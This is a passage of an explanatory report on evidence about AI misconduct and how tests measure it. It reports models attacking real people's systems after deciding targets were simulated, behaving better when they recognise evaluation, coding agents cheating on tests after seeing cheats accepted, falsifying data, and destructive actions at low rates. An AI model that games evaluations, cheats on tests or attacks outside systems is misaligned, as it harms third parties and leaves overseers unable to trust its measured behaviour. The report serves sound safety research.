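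*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation to find out why it happened. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so it evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

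In other cases, a mistaken belief can better excuse a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions told them they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Accurate instructions might have prevented those four incidents, whereas Mythos 5 often attacked in AISI's replays even where it could say that the harm would be real.

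Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

The distinction matters because awareness of being tested could by itself produce a large apparent improvement. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 2% when it believes it is being tested. If the share of runs in which it believes it is being tested rises from 20% to 90%, the measured attack rate falls from 16.4% to 3.8%, even though the model would behave the same as before in real use.

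Awareness can also have the opposite effect. Mythos 5 appears to have attacked partly because it thought the people were not real. A model that does this would behave better in the real world than in tests if it could tell them apart. Mythos 5 could not, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

### Agents that copy or rely on each other

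Companies increasingly run agents in groups, partly so that agents can check each other's work. But agents may also learn to cheat from each other. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports that, in a Harvard preprint by Sumer Vaid, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

A small test by Mawer had a different result. Mawer put an approved cheat into a program's tests and ran the coding agent Claude Code on the program 200 times. Claude Code never removed the cheat or copied it, so the true rate of copying in that set-up is probably below 1.5%.

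The two results need not conflict, because Vaid's agents saw a teammate rewarded for cheating, while Mawer's only worked near an old cheat. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code. That is plausible, but Mawer tested only one agent on one program, which isn't enough to establish it.

A group could also become less careful without any cheating, if each agent left problems for the others to catch. That could cancel the benefit of extra checks. If one agent working alone catches 80% of problems, three such agents checking independently would miss less than 1%. But if each relaxes because the others are also checking, and catches only 40%, the three together would miss about 22%, slightly more than the 20% a single careful agent misses.

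### When incidents become rarer but more serious

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report Anthropic published with the model in April 2026, describes it as the company's "best-aligned model" so far and also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains how both can be true using the card's comparison to mountain guides, in which an experienced guide is more careful than a beginner but also leads climbers to more dangerous places. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) accordingly has separate sections on possible sources of misalignment and on relevant capabilities, which include the ability to keep secrets and to reason in ways that nobody can read.

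The expected harm from misconduct can be written as

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of misconduct × average harm per case

Better alignment lowers the share of tasks in which a model causes harm. Greater capability can raise the number of tasks, because people find more uses for the model, and the harm per case, because the model can do more. If the share of harmful tasks halves while the number of tasks triples and the average harm per case stays the same, total expected harm rises by half.

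OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of a model that misbehaves less often but could do more harm when it does. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating made its time horizon hard to estimate. Astra is also much better at hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that average success at multi-stage attacks rose from 27% to 59%.

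If the harm per case were proportional to success at such attacks, expected harm per task would rise by about 9% even though the rate halved. This is not an estimate of Astra's actual risk, because most of OpenAI's flags presumably had nothing to do with hacking. But it shows that expected harm can rise despite a halved rate when a relevant skill has more than doubled.

The lower rate may also partly reflect Astra's awareness of being tested. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the safety organisation Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less than Sol but recognised far more often that it was being evaluated.

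So far, most reported incidents have done limited damage. In the database of user reports, 40.7% of incidents caused no real damage and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. An essay with the same title argues that losses of thousands of dollars look small only because people still give agents small jobs. If so, the same rate of misconduct would do much more damage once agents manage larger budgets and more important systems.

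Even a low rate of destructive behavior produces many incidents at that scale, and tests can easily miss it. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final version of Mythos Preview attempted something destructive in 0.3% of cases in one of Anthropic's evaluations. An agent with this rate would have about a 74% chance of completing 100 test runs without making such an attempt. In a million similar runs, it would make about 3,000.
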